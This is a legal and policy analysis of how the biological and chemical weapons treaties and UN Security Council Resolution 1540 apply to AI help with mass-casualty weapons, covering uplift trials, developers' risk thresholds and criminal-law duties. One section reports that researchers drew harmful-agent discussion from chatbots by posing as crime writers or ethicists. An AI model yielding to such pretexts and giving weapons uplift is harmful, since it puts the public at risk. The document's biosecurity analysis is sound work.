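# State Duties to Prevent AI-Enabled Mass-Casualty Weapons and Their Implementation in National Criminal Law

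## How AI could assist weapon-making, and the legal terms the subject needs

An AI-enabled mass-casualty weapon is a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon made with help from an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The weapon itself need not contain any AI. Biological weapons spread germs or toxins, chemical weapons poison people, nuclear weapons release the energy of the atomic nucleus, and radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Specialists call these CBRN weapons, and legal texts often call them weapons of mass destruction. International law requires states to keep them from private individuals and groups, known in law as non-state actors. AI matters to this obligation because a system that can teach chemistry or design a protein may also help someone who wants to make such a weapon.

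The term leaves out autonomous conventional weapons, such as a drone that selects its own target and kills with ordinary explosives. It also leaves out AI in nuclear command. Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution?*, report that several nuclear-armed states are testing or using AI for early warning and targeting. The danger there is that a government could misread a crisis and fire weapons it already has.

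### Stages of a weapons effort and kinds of AI help

A weapons effort begins with planning, which involves choosing a weapon and learning how it works. The makers must then acquire materials and equipment, make the weapon, and deliver it to a target. Bajema and Zarka, writing for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), divide the making into producing the dangerous material and "weaponisation", which turns that material into something usable. They stress that a group must master every stage, so help with design is of little use to someone who cannot obtain the material.

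Chatbots are the most familiar source of help. A general-purpose model such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini can explain a textbook, compare options, draft a plan and suggest why an experiment went wrong. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. Anyone can use a chatbot, but it can give false answers that sound confident, and a beginner will have trouble spotting them.

Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data to predict or design molecules, genes or organisms. They are dual-use, meaning they can serve peaceful or hostile purposes, because a weapon-maker might want the same abilities that drug researchers rely on. The tools produce only designs. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points out that a design may not work, and that someone still has to physically make and test it to find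 out.

Agents are AI models connected to software tools, which let them carry out tasks with many steps rather than only describe them. This makes the distinction between chatbots and design tools less clear. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, agents can increasingly do some design work on their own, which gives more people some of the capabilities of specialist software and lets experts test far more designs. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, adds that the tooling around a model can enable assistance that the model alone would withhold. Some laboratories now run experiments with little or no human participation, so agents could eventually conduct physical experiments as well.

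### Evidence of uplift

Uplift is the ability an AI system adds to what a person could do with other available means. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) counts only the increase over other public sources, such as internet search, the open literature and community forums, and covers only scenarios aimed at a hundred or more casualties. By that measure, even an alarming chatbot answer provides no uplift if an ordinary search would have turned up the same information.

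In April 2026 the New York Times published an article by Gabriel Dance, *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had shown Dance conversations in which chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic discussed harmful agents and ways of using them. Esvelt sometimes posed as a crime writer or an ethicist, but often asked as a scientist. In August the Walsroder Zeitung's *Chatbots liefern Bauplan für biologische Waffen* (2026) carried a similar account from David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who was so shocked by a chatbot's suggestions that he had to go out for some air. Both men are experts, and their alarm is evidence that the models will discuss dangerous matters in detail. But an expert knows what to ask and can tell a good answer from a bad one, so these accounts do not show whether a beginner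 could use the same text. Researchers have tried to find out with controlled trials.

Early trials with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, found no statistically significant effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) later found a large effect on computer-based work. It compared novices who had large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) with novices who had only the internet. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and over 17% with LLMs. The headline figure of "4.16 times" compares odds, so it slightly overstates the rise in accuracy. On a test of practical virology questions, the average score rose from 0.051 to 0.277.

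Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) found a different result for laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the largest trial of this kind. They gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. The tasks used a harmless virus to model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half the participants had only the internet, while the rest also had the frontier models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

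AI made no measurable difference to the main outcome, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, which proved too high. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that forecasts made beforehand by 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists were also too high. There were signs of a smaller benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible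 range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's report from November, describes a newer but much smaller trial. Novices used either the new Beam model or Kimi K3, a rival, to write plans, but did no laboratory work. The developer concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial is weak evidence for that conclusion because it had only a handful of participants, one of them an outlier, and the developer acknowledges that the results were not statistically significant.

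### Whether skill and materials still stand in the way

Tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from practice and that nobody has fully written down, is the usual explanation for why AI helped so much on the computer and so little at the bench. Lalitha Sundaram, a biosecurity researcher at Cambridge, calls the step from the digital to the physical world a significant pinch point and doubts that instructions from a chatbot would be enough to produce a usable weapon. She cites a March 2025 report in which the US National Academies judged that AI tools could help to design toxins and other molecules but could not modify or create pathogens. The Academies also found that better design tools do not necessarily ease the physical bottlenecks. Their judgment of what AI could do describes the tools of early 2025 and may be out of date, but the finding about bottlenecks depends less on how good the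 tools are.

Newer work has weakened the tacit-knowledge argument but has not refuted it. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found in the transcripts of the 2025 trial that the models had often given wrong advice. 2026 models did better on the examples they checked. If bad advice caused part of the failure, better models will remove that part. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. The trial gives them some support, since more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, a skill previously thought hard to learn without a teacher.

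But the trial supplied the building, equipment and materials. It did not test whether someone could obtain them without attracting attention, or work in secret and put all the steps together. Those may be the harder problems for a weapon-maker, and a chatbot cannot supply controlled substances.

The obstacles also differ by weapon, and the VCDNP's expert survey helps compare them. The survey was part of Bajema and Zarka's September 2025 study, which the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency funded. It put about 150 questions to specialists in weapons, science, policy and AI. Most were from the United States and allied countries, and each answered only questions in their own field. The survey did not cover radiological weapons.

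| Weapon | Respondents per core question | Where experts expected AI to help | What they thought would remain hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 20–42 | Simulation, design and efficient manufacture, mainly for states | Obtaining fissile material; secret design data; complex production |
| Biological | 29–53 | Early research and design; automation for well-resourced groups | Hands-on skill; the unpredictability of living things |
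| Chemical | 17–34 | Predicting toxicity; designing molecules; finding information | Safe handling; quantities of raw material; skilled production |

The published results use words such as "most" and "a majority" rather than average scores, so they do not show how much higher the experts rated one danger than another. Broadly, the experts saw the least change in nuclear weapons and expected more in biology and chemistry, chiefly at the design stage. They called AI "an accelerator, not an equaliser", meaning that it most helps people who already have expertise and money. Many interviewees also thought that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions is probably unable to act on the answers. Bajema and Zarka add that few non-state actors have moved from interest in such weapons to action, and that guns and explosives are easier to get and control. These judgements all predate the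 models of 2026.

### How developers rate their own models

AI companies have to decide how dangerous a model is before they have all the evidence. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain a weapon with catastrophic potential and deploy it. It reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the few world-leading specialists whom even a well-funded team would need for a novel weapon.

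Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September places its Claude Mythos 5.1 model at CB-1 and below CB-2. In the summary, Anthropic judges that the model has CB-1 capabilities, but in the detailed section it says that this is difficult to establish with full confidence and that it treats its models as having them out of caution. Outside experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median was 2. Two chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, a third gave it 0, and nobody gave it a 4. In a separate exercise on defending crops against an engineered disease, graders could not reliably distinguish general biologists' plans from plant specialists' plans when both groups had AI help. In an outside review, MCNAIR notes how much the CB-2 finding depends on human-run exercises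 like these.

In November the company released a successor in two forms. Fable is available to everyone and has strong biology safeguards, while Mythos is available to organisations the company has vetted (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

OpenAI was similarly cautious when it launched ChatGPT agent in 2025. It treated the system as "High" risk in biology and chemistry, while acknowledging it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice. The "Critical" rating in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is for cybersecurity, not weapons. Google DeepMind (2025) also sets critical capability levels for its models, and in April 2026 it added a tier to give earlier warning.

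A criminal court cannot convict someone on the kind of suspicion that is enough for a company to act, so the rest of the discussion requires some legal terms.

### State duties and personal crimes

A treaty is an agreement between states, and its duties normally fall on them. A state that promised to outlaw a weapon and never did has broken international law. Other states can demand that it comply and repair the harm, but nobody goes to prison for the breach. A crime is an act for which a court can punish a person or, in some countries, a company. For most weapons offences, the court needs a national law that defines the crime and sets the penalty. Implementing legislation is national law that carries out a treaty.

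A state's breach of international law and an individual's crime can each occur without the other. If a man makes a toxin at home in a country that never passed the law its treaty required, the state is in breach, but he may go free. Someone might still make a toxin in a country with good laws and competent police. He would then be guilty of a crime, though the state may have done everything international law required.

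The fault element, or mens rea, is the state of mind that an offence requires. It may be intention (the person means to cause the result), knowledge (they are aware of the relevant facts) or recklessness (they see a serious risk and take it without good reason). Definitions vary between countries. The fault element is especially important in cases involving AI, because a virology student and a would-be poisoner can type the same question.

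A preparatory offence is a crime that is complete before any harm occurs. Examples are attempt; conspiracy, which is an agreement to commit a crime; solicitation, which is asking someone else to commit it; and possession of something for a hostile purpose. If the trials are any guide, many people who seek a weapon with AI's help will fail after planning the weapon but before completing it, and a preparatory offence may be the only crime they have committed.

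Complicity, also called aiding and abetting, is criminal responsibility for helping or encouraging another person's crime. A friend who buys equipment for a weapon-maker, knowing what it is for, may be guilty even if he never touches the weapon. The helper must also have a guilty state of mind, and countries disagree on whether knowing about the crime is enough or whether he must want it to happen.

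In practice these rules work in sequence. International law places a duty on the state, and the legislature turns that duty into a national offence. Someone, perhaps an AI company or a firm that screens orders for synthetic DNA, then has to detect the suspect. At trial a prosecutor must prove both the act and the fault element. Other states and international bodies check whether the state has done what it promised. A failure at an early step is hard to correct later, since the police cannot arrest anyone for an offence that the legislature never created.

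## What the biological and chemical weapons treaties oblige states to do

Two treaties contain most of the law on biological and chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025, bringing its membership to 190 states, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) came into force in 1997 and is much more detailed. Tuzmukhamedov (2021) points out in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...* that the whole BWC is barely half as long as one article of the CWC. The BWC's negotiators left most terms undefined and created no inspectorate, so the answer to a question about AI often depends on how one reads a single phrase.

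### What the treaties ban

Article I of the BWC commits each state "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. The ban covers germs, other biological agents and toxins (poisons that living things produce) if their type and quantity have no peaceful justification, such as preventing disease or protecting people. It also covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use these agents or toxins "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". Article I does not explicitly ban their use, but members have agreed at several review conferences that hostile use is effectively a violation too.

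Under this approach, which lawyers call the general-purpose criterion, the ban depends on what the material is for, not on whether it appears in a list. A vaccine laboratory may keep a small stock of a dangerous virus, but the same virus is a biological weapon if a state grows it to infect an enemy's troops. Quantity also matters, because a laboratory will have trouble justifying a stock far larger than its research could need.

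The CWC takes a similar approach. Article II, as published by the treaty's oversight body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), defines toxic chemicals and their ingredients as chemical weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities suit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. The CWC's lists of chemicals, called Schedules, determine which chemicals inspectors monitor, but a chemical that appears on no Schedule can still be a weapon. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis*, a government commentary, explains that the broad definition is meant to cover unknown and future chemicals as well as known ones.

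### Agents that AI designs

Article I of the BWC applies to agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", and the CWC uses almost the same words for toxic chemicals. A virus made from an AI model's design is therefore a biological agent under the BWC, even if nothing like it exists in nature.

The rules of interpretation in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties support this conclusion. Article 31 requires an interpreter to start with the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and to consider the parties' later agreements and practice. Article 32 allows supplementary aids such as the negotiating history. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (Alexanian, Berman and colleagues, 2026) applies these rules to DNA and RNA that companies make to order. The same reasoning applies equally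 well to agents that AI designs.

The BWC's text does not limit the ban to any particular way of making an agent. The treaty's purpose, according to its preamble, is to "exclude completely the possibility" that anyone will use biological agents as weapons, and an exception for new methods would defeat that purpose. Article XII requires the members to consider new science when they review the treaty. They did so in 2011, when the Seventh Review Conference reaffirmed that Article I covers new advances throughout the life sciences and in "other fields of science relevant to the Convention". Computer science is surely one of those fields if it produces designs for pathogens.

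Alexanian and colleagues also rely on two more general principles. Under evolutionary interpretation, a broad term such as "biological agents" covers later technical changes that its drafters could not have foreseen. Under technological neutrality, international law applies to new technology unless a rule excludes it. The International Court of Justice took this approach in 1996, when it advised that the existing law on force and armed conflict applied to nuclear weapons. Neither principle is strictly needed here, because the wording of Article I is already broad enough. In *The INTENT Framework*, Bijl, Cürük and Ding likewise say that AI-designed pathogens fall under the BWC because its test is purpose rather than technology.

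A design that exists only in a computer file is a harder case. The file is not an agent, but Article I also bans developing agents, so a government that used AI to design a pathogen for war could be in breach before anyone made the pathogen. However, the article does not mention research, and the BWC does not specify when research becomes development.

### Helping others to make weapons

Article III of the BWC prohibits states from transferring biological weapons to "any recipient whatsoever", which includes terrorist groups. It also prohibits them from assisting, encouraging or inducing any state, group of states or international organisation to make or acquire such weapons. Read literally, this second prohibition does not cover advice to a private group.

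Some readers give the ban a wider meaning. Tuzmukhamedov cites the arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat, who assumed that it was also meant to cover "sub-national groups or individuals". UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the United Nations disarmament office, likewise describes the article as barring help to "anyone". The treaty's text does not contain this wider ban, but that has mattered less since 2004, when Security Council Resolution 1540 barred states from supporting non-state actors who seek such weapons.

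Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention bars states from assisting, encouraging or inducing "anyone", "in any way", to do what the treaty forbids. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site commentary confirms that this ban covers help to a corporation or an individual.

### The duty to control private people

Article IV of the BWC also covers people who act without a state's help. It requires the state to take "any necessary measures" to "prohibit and prevent" them from developing, making, acquiring or keeping biological weapons. The duty applies on the state's territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. A state can prohibit these activities by passing a law, but preventing them takes more, because a law that nobody enforces will stop very few people.

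Article IV does not mention criminal law. A state could argue that licences, inspections and fines are enough, and the text alone does not fully rule this out. The members weakened that argument at the Sixth, Seventh and Eighth Review Conferences, which referred to legislative, administrative and judicial measures, "including penal legislation". Such statements carry weight because Article 31 of the Vienna Convention makes later agreement among the parties relevant to what a treaty means. A member with no criminal law on biological weapons would now find its position difficult to defend, though it still has wide freedom over the offences and the penalties. The UN's guide for national officials on implementing the treaty (UNODA, 2023) has a module on penal measures, but it has no formal status and adds no obligations.

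Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is much more explicit. Each state must prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids states to do, and this duty includes "enacting penal legislation". The state must also extend that legislation to its own nationals wherever they are. If a chemist from a member state makes a chemical weapon abroad, his home country's law must cover the crime, even if the country where he works has no such law. This rule covers only natural persons, so a state need not extend its law to a company's conduct in another country. The BWC does not require states to extend their laws to nationals abroad.

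Even the CWC leaves states some choice of penalties. According to an OPCW paper on national legislation, penal laws may use either criminal or administrative sanctions. The OPCW's general guidance, however, lists laws that criminalise prohibited conduct among the treaty's specific requirements. A state that punished the making of a chemical weapon only with administrative fines would be interpreting "penal" very broadly.

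The treaties also differ on assistance, which is important for AI companies. Article VII of the CWC requires each member to apply every prohibition on states to private persons, so members must forbid people and companies from assisting anyone with a chemical weapon. Article IV of the BWC covers making, acquiring and keeping a weapon, but does not mention assisting. Most countries will cover assistance through their ordinary law of complicity, but the BWC does not expressly require them to.

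Toxins fall under both treaties, and the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* notes that laboratories can synthesise many of them. The same AI biological design tool could therefore produce a toxin, which is subject to the CWC's stricter duties, and a virus, which falls only under the BWC.

### Whether the ban reaches an AI model

It is less clear whether an AI system can itself fall within either ban. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and its answer to a question is usually text. Neither can infect or poison anyone, so neither is an agent, a toxin or a toxic chemical. Any argument that the treaties cover them has to rely on the words "equipment", "means of delivery" or "assist".

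The BWC covers equipment only if it is designed to "use such agents or toxins" for hostile purposes. An ordinary chatbot does not qualify because it is designed for general use. A model trained specially for weapons work would have a hostile purpose, but if it only helped to design or grow the agent, it would still not qualify, because it would be a tool for making a weapon rather than using one.

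The negotiating history weakly supports the same conclusion. In the 1990s the members set up the BWC Ad Hoc Group to draft an addition to the treaty, and one draft contained a proposed definition of weapons, equipment and means of delivery. It mentioned items "loaded with" agents, or with special features for loading them, which suggests that at least some negotiators were thinking of physical devices. This wording was in square brackets, meaning it had not been agreed. Some delegates objected to any definition because it would in effect amend the treaty. The negotiations collapsed in 2001, so the draft is poor evidence of what the members as a whole believed.

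The CWC's equipment clause is narrower still, covering only equipment "specifically designed for use directly in connection with" the use of chemical munitions and devices. In the American commentary, "directly" means "solely", so artillery that can fire both chemical and ordinary shells falls outside the definition. By the same reasoning, a general-purpose chatbot could hardly count as a chemical weapon.

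Separate rules in the CWC cover chemical weapons production facilities, including the equipment inside them. Software that runs a production line might count as part of that equipment. But the definition depends on chemicals passing through the plant, so it probably excludes a chatbot that gives advice from a data centre.

A means of delivery carries the agent to its target. Software written to make a drone spread a toxin might count as one, at least as part of the drone, but an explanation of how such a drone works would not.

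The assistance clauses fit AI better because they cover conduct rather than objects. Advice can count as assistance even if its source is not a weapon. If a government laboratory used its own AI system to design a pathogen for an ally's weapons programme, the government would breach Article III of the BWC whether or not the AI system counted as equipment.

The clauses bind states, but most of the leading AI systems belong to private companies. A company is not part of the state merely because it has offices in the country, so a dangerous answer from its chatbot is not normally assistance by the government. The CWC applies to the company through national law, because Article VII obliges the state to forbid such assistance. Neither treaty specifies how much the helper must know, so national law must settle whether a developer "assists" a customer whose purpose it never learned.

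It is also unclear whether a government would breach the CWC by releasing an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter because its trained parameters are public. Its users might include someone who wanted a chemical weapon, and the treaty's phrase "in any way, anyone" is very broad. But the help must be for something the treaty prohibits. A research tool released for everybody does not obviously provide such help, unless perhaps the government knew that its main value was for weapons.

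### The argument for controlling synthetic DNA

Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires states to prevent people from making biological weapons. To do that, a state may have to control some of the materials and services needed to make them. Alexanian and colleagues make this argument about synthetic DNA and RNA, which companies produce from a digital sequence that the customer sends. They conclude that states should require those companies to check both the sequence and the customer.

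Synthetic DNA falls within the treaties because they cover agents made by any method. Articles III and IV of the BWC require effective controls against its misuse, but those controls must leave room for the exchange of materials, equipment and information for peaceful purposes, which Article X protects. Since no customer will admit to making a weapon, companies that sell synthetic DNA need a substitute for direct evidence of intent. They can check what is being ordered and who is ordering it, and most legitimate orders can still go ahead without delay.

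A narrower reading of Article I could undermine this argument. Under this reading, which Alexanian and colleagues call "minimalist", any peaceful reason for having a material, however slight, takes it outside the ban. Article IV would then give states no duty to restrict the material, and Article X would push them to share it. Alexanian and colleagues reject this reading because governments already weigh the benefits of risky research against its dangers and restrict materials that have genuine peaceful uses.

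State practice on synthetic DNA itself is more mixed. Every state that Alexanian and colleagues know to have synthesis companies, including China, India, Japan, the United States and the EU members, covers genetic material in its export controls. Controls on transfers within a country are much less consistent. The United States, Britain, France, Denmark, Hungary and South Africa have domestic lists that cover synthetic DNA, but most domestic lists in the review do not.

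The evidence supports a duty to do something effective about synthetic DNA, but it does not quite establish a duty to adopt screening in particular. Alexanian and colleagues acknowledge that no review conference agreement has specifically addressed screening, and they recommend that states recognise it as "consistent with" the BWC. A measure can be consistent with a treaty without being compulsory. If most members thought the BWC already required screening, more of them would probably have written it into domestic law.

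### How far the argument applies to AI models

Part of the reasoning applies readily to AI. Article IV is about preventing weapons, and it does not limit states to controls on germs or laboratories. If an AI model gave untrained people a reliable way to make a biological weapon, a government that knew this and did nothing would struggle to show that it had taken all necessary measures. Checking both the request and the customer also suits AI, and Anthropic already does something similar by offering separate model versions to the public and to vetted organisations.

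The first step of the DNA argument does not apply to AI models, however. Synthetic DNA can be part of an agent, since a 2022 compilation of the members' past understandings mentions the "components" of biological agents and a viral gene fits that word naturally. Software does not fit it, so an AI model can fall under the treaty only through the duty to prevent, as one of many things that a state might need to regulate.

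The duty therefore depends on what counts as "necessary", which leaves governments plenty of discretion. A government might argue that controls on chatbots are unnecessary, citing the 2025 laboratory trial in which AI made no measurable difference to the main outcome. It might add that screening DNA orders would stop a would-be attacker whatever a chatbot had told him. The trial is now weaker support for that position because newer models give better advice, and the screening argument depends on the government having effective screening. A measure that seemed excessive for the chatbots of 2023 may become necessary as models improve, but the BWC sets no threshold for deciding when.

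A state's duty can also depend on where the help is received. Suppose a company in one country runs a chatbot that advises someone making a biological weapon in another. The weapon-maker's state clearly has a duty under Article IV, because he is working on its territory. The company's state can argue that no one under its jurisdiction is developing a weapon. That argument is much weaker for a chemical weapon, because the CWC requires each state to forbid people on its territory to assist "anyone", with no exception for people abroad.

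Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention is a further obstacle to strict controls. It encourages states to exchange equipment, materials and "scientific and technological information", which could include the AI models that researchers use to develop medicines and vaccines. Its limits are uncertain because, as Shearer, Vahey and colleagues observe, each state decides for itself what the article covers and what counts as compliance. Developing countries in particular have resisted controls that might cut them off from new technology. Iran argued in 2015 that scientific advances must not become a pretext for trade restrictions. A paper from the Non-Aligned Movement, a group that includes most developing countries, accepted that states need to regulate synthetic biology, provided that they do not hamper peaceful research.

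Alexanian and colleagues answer this objection by showing that screening can separate dangerous orders from harmless ones with little burden on honest customers. AI makes this harder because a company can compare the sequence in a DNA order with known threats, whereas the purpose of a question to a chatbot is often unclear from its wording. Once somebody has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot check the questions. The developer's government could restrict the model's release, but that would also affect every peaceful user. Controls on access to the most dangerous capabilities are therefore easier to reconcile with Article X than a general ban on publishing capable models.

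### Objections to a test based on purpose

The ban is broad enough to cover new technology, but this breadth also makes it hard to apply. Bijl and colleagues support the BWC's definition but identify two problems: hostile intent is difficult to prove, and states can disagree about what counts as a weapon. In 1996 Cuba accused the United States of spreading a crop pest from an aircraft. In the BWC meetings that followed, members could not agree whether the treaty covered insects, and Denmark and the Netherlands said it did not. In 2022 Russia alleged that the United States was backing biological weapons programmes in Ukraine, and other governments dismissed the claim as disinformation.

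This problem is worse for AI than for materials. Investigators who find bacteria can at least consider the type and quantity, and someone with litres of a dangerous culture in his garage would be expected to explain why. A chatbot conversation provides less evidence. The words may show a hostile purpose, but if they read like a student's questions, investigators will need other evidence.

Bijl and colleagues propose judging laboratories by four indicators: technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency. Each laboratory would receive a rating from Tier 1, for sound practice, to Tier 4, for signs of deliberate misuse or dangerous negligence. An inspector could then raise concerns without accusing a government of making weapons. They acknowledge that the scheme can blur the difference between carelessness and a deliberate violation. Because it rates facilities, it would also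 probably miss one person working at home with a chatbot.

Giordano (2025), in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, makes the more basic criticism that a modern weapon may be a "workflow" of data, design tools, DNA synthesis and repeated experiments rather than a distinct object. The BWC can prohibit the final product while leaving the legal status of the earlier steps unclear. NTI's *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025), a paper written for a biosecurity competition, similarly warns of an "accountability vacuum" and calls for a wider definition.

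Giordano is right that the text gives little guidance on the earlier steps, but a new definition could make matters worse. Any list of forbidden tools would soon be out of date, and a narrow one might suggest that everything else was lawful. His proposal avoids some of this danger by keeping the general ban and adding an annex on new technologies and signs of suspicious activity, which the members would update regularly. The CWC already combines a broad ban with lists that guide enforcement without limiting what the ban covers.

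An annex would still need political agreement. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) covered national implementation and compliance, among other subjects, and SIPRI reports that the group had moved from general debate to drafting text. At the end of 2025, procedural disputes prevented the group from adopting a final substantive report.

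## Resolution 1540 and the treaties on nuclear and terrorist weapons

The biological and chemical weapons treaties bind only the states that have joined them. In April 2004 the Security Council adopted *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004), which requires every UN member state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of private hands. *The International Legal Framework against Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear (CBRN) Terrorism* (2016), a training manual from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), describes Resolution 1540 as the first Council resolution to focus on non-state actors acquiring such weapons.

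### Why the Council acted and why the resolution binds every state

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments feared that terrorists would obtain far more destructive weapons. Britain's delegate told the UN Security Council that Osama bin Laden had called obtaining them a duty. There was also a black market in nuclear parts. In 2004, RFE/RL reported Pakistan's recent admission that the father of its nuclear weapons programme was involved in a network selling such parts to North Korea and Libya.

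The existing treaties were a poor defence against either danger. They dealt mainly with states and did not adequately cover private activity, as Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004) explain in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a briefing for the research institute Chatham House. Membership was also incomplete. At the time the UN had 191 members, while the BWC had 151 parties and the CWC 164.

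Resolution 1540 binds even states that never agreed to it, because all UN members have accepted the Charter. Under Article 25, they agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions. Chapter VII gives the Council power to act against threats to international peace, and the resolution declares that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons is such a threat. Article 103 gives members' duties under the Charter priority over their other international obligations.

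The resolution binds states only where the Council "decides" that they shall do something, and the phrase "calls upon" marks a request. The resolution does not authorise anyone to use force against a state that fails to comply. Britain and the United States gave assurances on this point during the negotiations, and Britain said that any enforcement action would need a new Council decision.

### The three main duties

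Paragraph 1 prohibits states from giving "any form of support" to non-state actors who try to develop, acquire, make, possess, transport, transfer or use these weapons or their means of delivery. This duty concerns the state's own conduct. A state would breach it if a government laboratory let a terrorist group use its AI model to design a toxin, but help from a private company's chatbot would not normally count as state support.

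Paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540 requires states to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" that prohibit any non-state actor from making, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The laws must also prohibit attempting, assisting or financing these acts, or taking part in them as an accomplice. The ban applies "in particular for terrorist purposes", which makes terrorism the main concern but not a condition, so it also covers someone who makes a weapon because of a private grudge.

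The paragraph does not specify criminal penalties, and it lets states legislate "in accordance with their national procedures", but a modest fine for making a biological weapon could hardly count as "effective".

Paragraph 2 refers only to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so whether it covers radiological weapons is less clear. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst give terrorists making "dirty bombs" as an example of the people it covers. But a dirty bomb is a radiological weapon, and the ordinary meaning of "nuclear weapon" does not obviously include it.

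Paragraph 3 requires states to adopt domestic controls to prevent the weapons from spreading. States must account for and physically protect sensitive items, police their borders against trafficking, and control exports, transit and re-export. They must also control the financing and transport services that support this trade. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst point out that these controls apply whether the buyer is a government, a company, an armed group or a terrorist.

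### Whether the resolution covers AI software and advice

Paragraph 3 requires controls over "related materials". A footnote defines these as materials, equipment and technology that could be used to design, develop, produce or use a weapon or its means of delivery, and that are either covered by a relevant multilateral treaty or arrangement or included on a national control list.

Some biological design tools could meet the condition about usefulness, but the condition about lists is harder to meet. The definition mentions technology and not software, although "technology" is probably broad enough to include it. Whether the software is listed matters more. However useful a model's weights might be to a weapon-maker, they are not related materials unless a list or treaty covers the model. A state can change this by adding that type of model to its control list.

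This makes the duty partly circular, because paragraph 6 only "calls upon" states to draw up control lists. The text also leaves it unclear whose list counts. Pakistan objected in 2004 that lists prepared by closed groups of exporting countries could not automatically apply to outsiders. One country might therefore control an AI model that its neighbour leaves unrestricted.

Advice fits the definition less well than software does. A chatbot's answer might count as technology if it reproduced technical data that a list already covered, but a general explanation of chemistry would not. In British export law of the time, the title of the 2003 order names "Transfer of Technology" and "Provision of Technical Assistance" separately. This is slight evidence that British officials did not assume a rule on technology would cover expert help.

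Paragraph 3 can be read more broadly. It requires "effective measures" against proliferation, "including" controls over related materials, so other measures may also be required. On this reading, a state might have to regulate a dangerous AI model that no list mentions. But the detailed duties that follow all concern physical protection, borders and trade in "such items". They read like rules for goods, and a duty to test chatbots would be hard to derive from them.

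The word "assist" in paragraph 2 is much more useful because it does not depend on any list and can cover advice as well as equipment. The resolution defines a non-state actor as an individual or entity not acting under a state's lawful authority, and Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst conclude that this includes ordinary commercial firms. The law must therefore forbid AI companies, like other non-state actors, from assisting a weapon-maker.

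Paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540 requires states to prohibit assistance as well as weapon-making itself. The BWC's duty to control private people does not expressly cover assistance. Paragraph 2 makes no exception for help sent abroad, so a company's state must prohibit it from assisting a weapon-maker in another country, even if nobody on the state's own territory is making a weapon.

However, paragraph 2 does not specify the fault element. National law should cover a company whose staff learn that a customer is making a biological weapon and keep his account open so that he can continue asking questions. If the company does not know what he is doing, the paragraph does not clearly require the state to punish it. The word "appropriate" lets legislatures require knowledge or intention, as they usually do for complicity.

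### Whether the resolution needs an update

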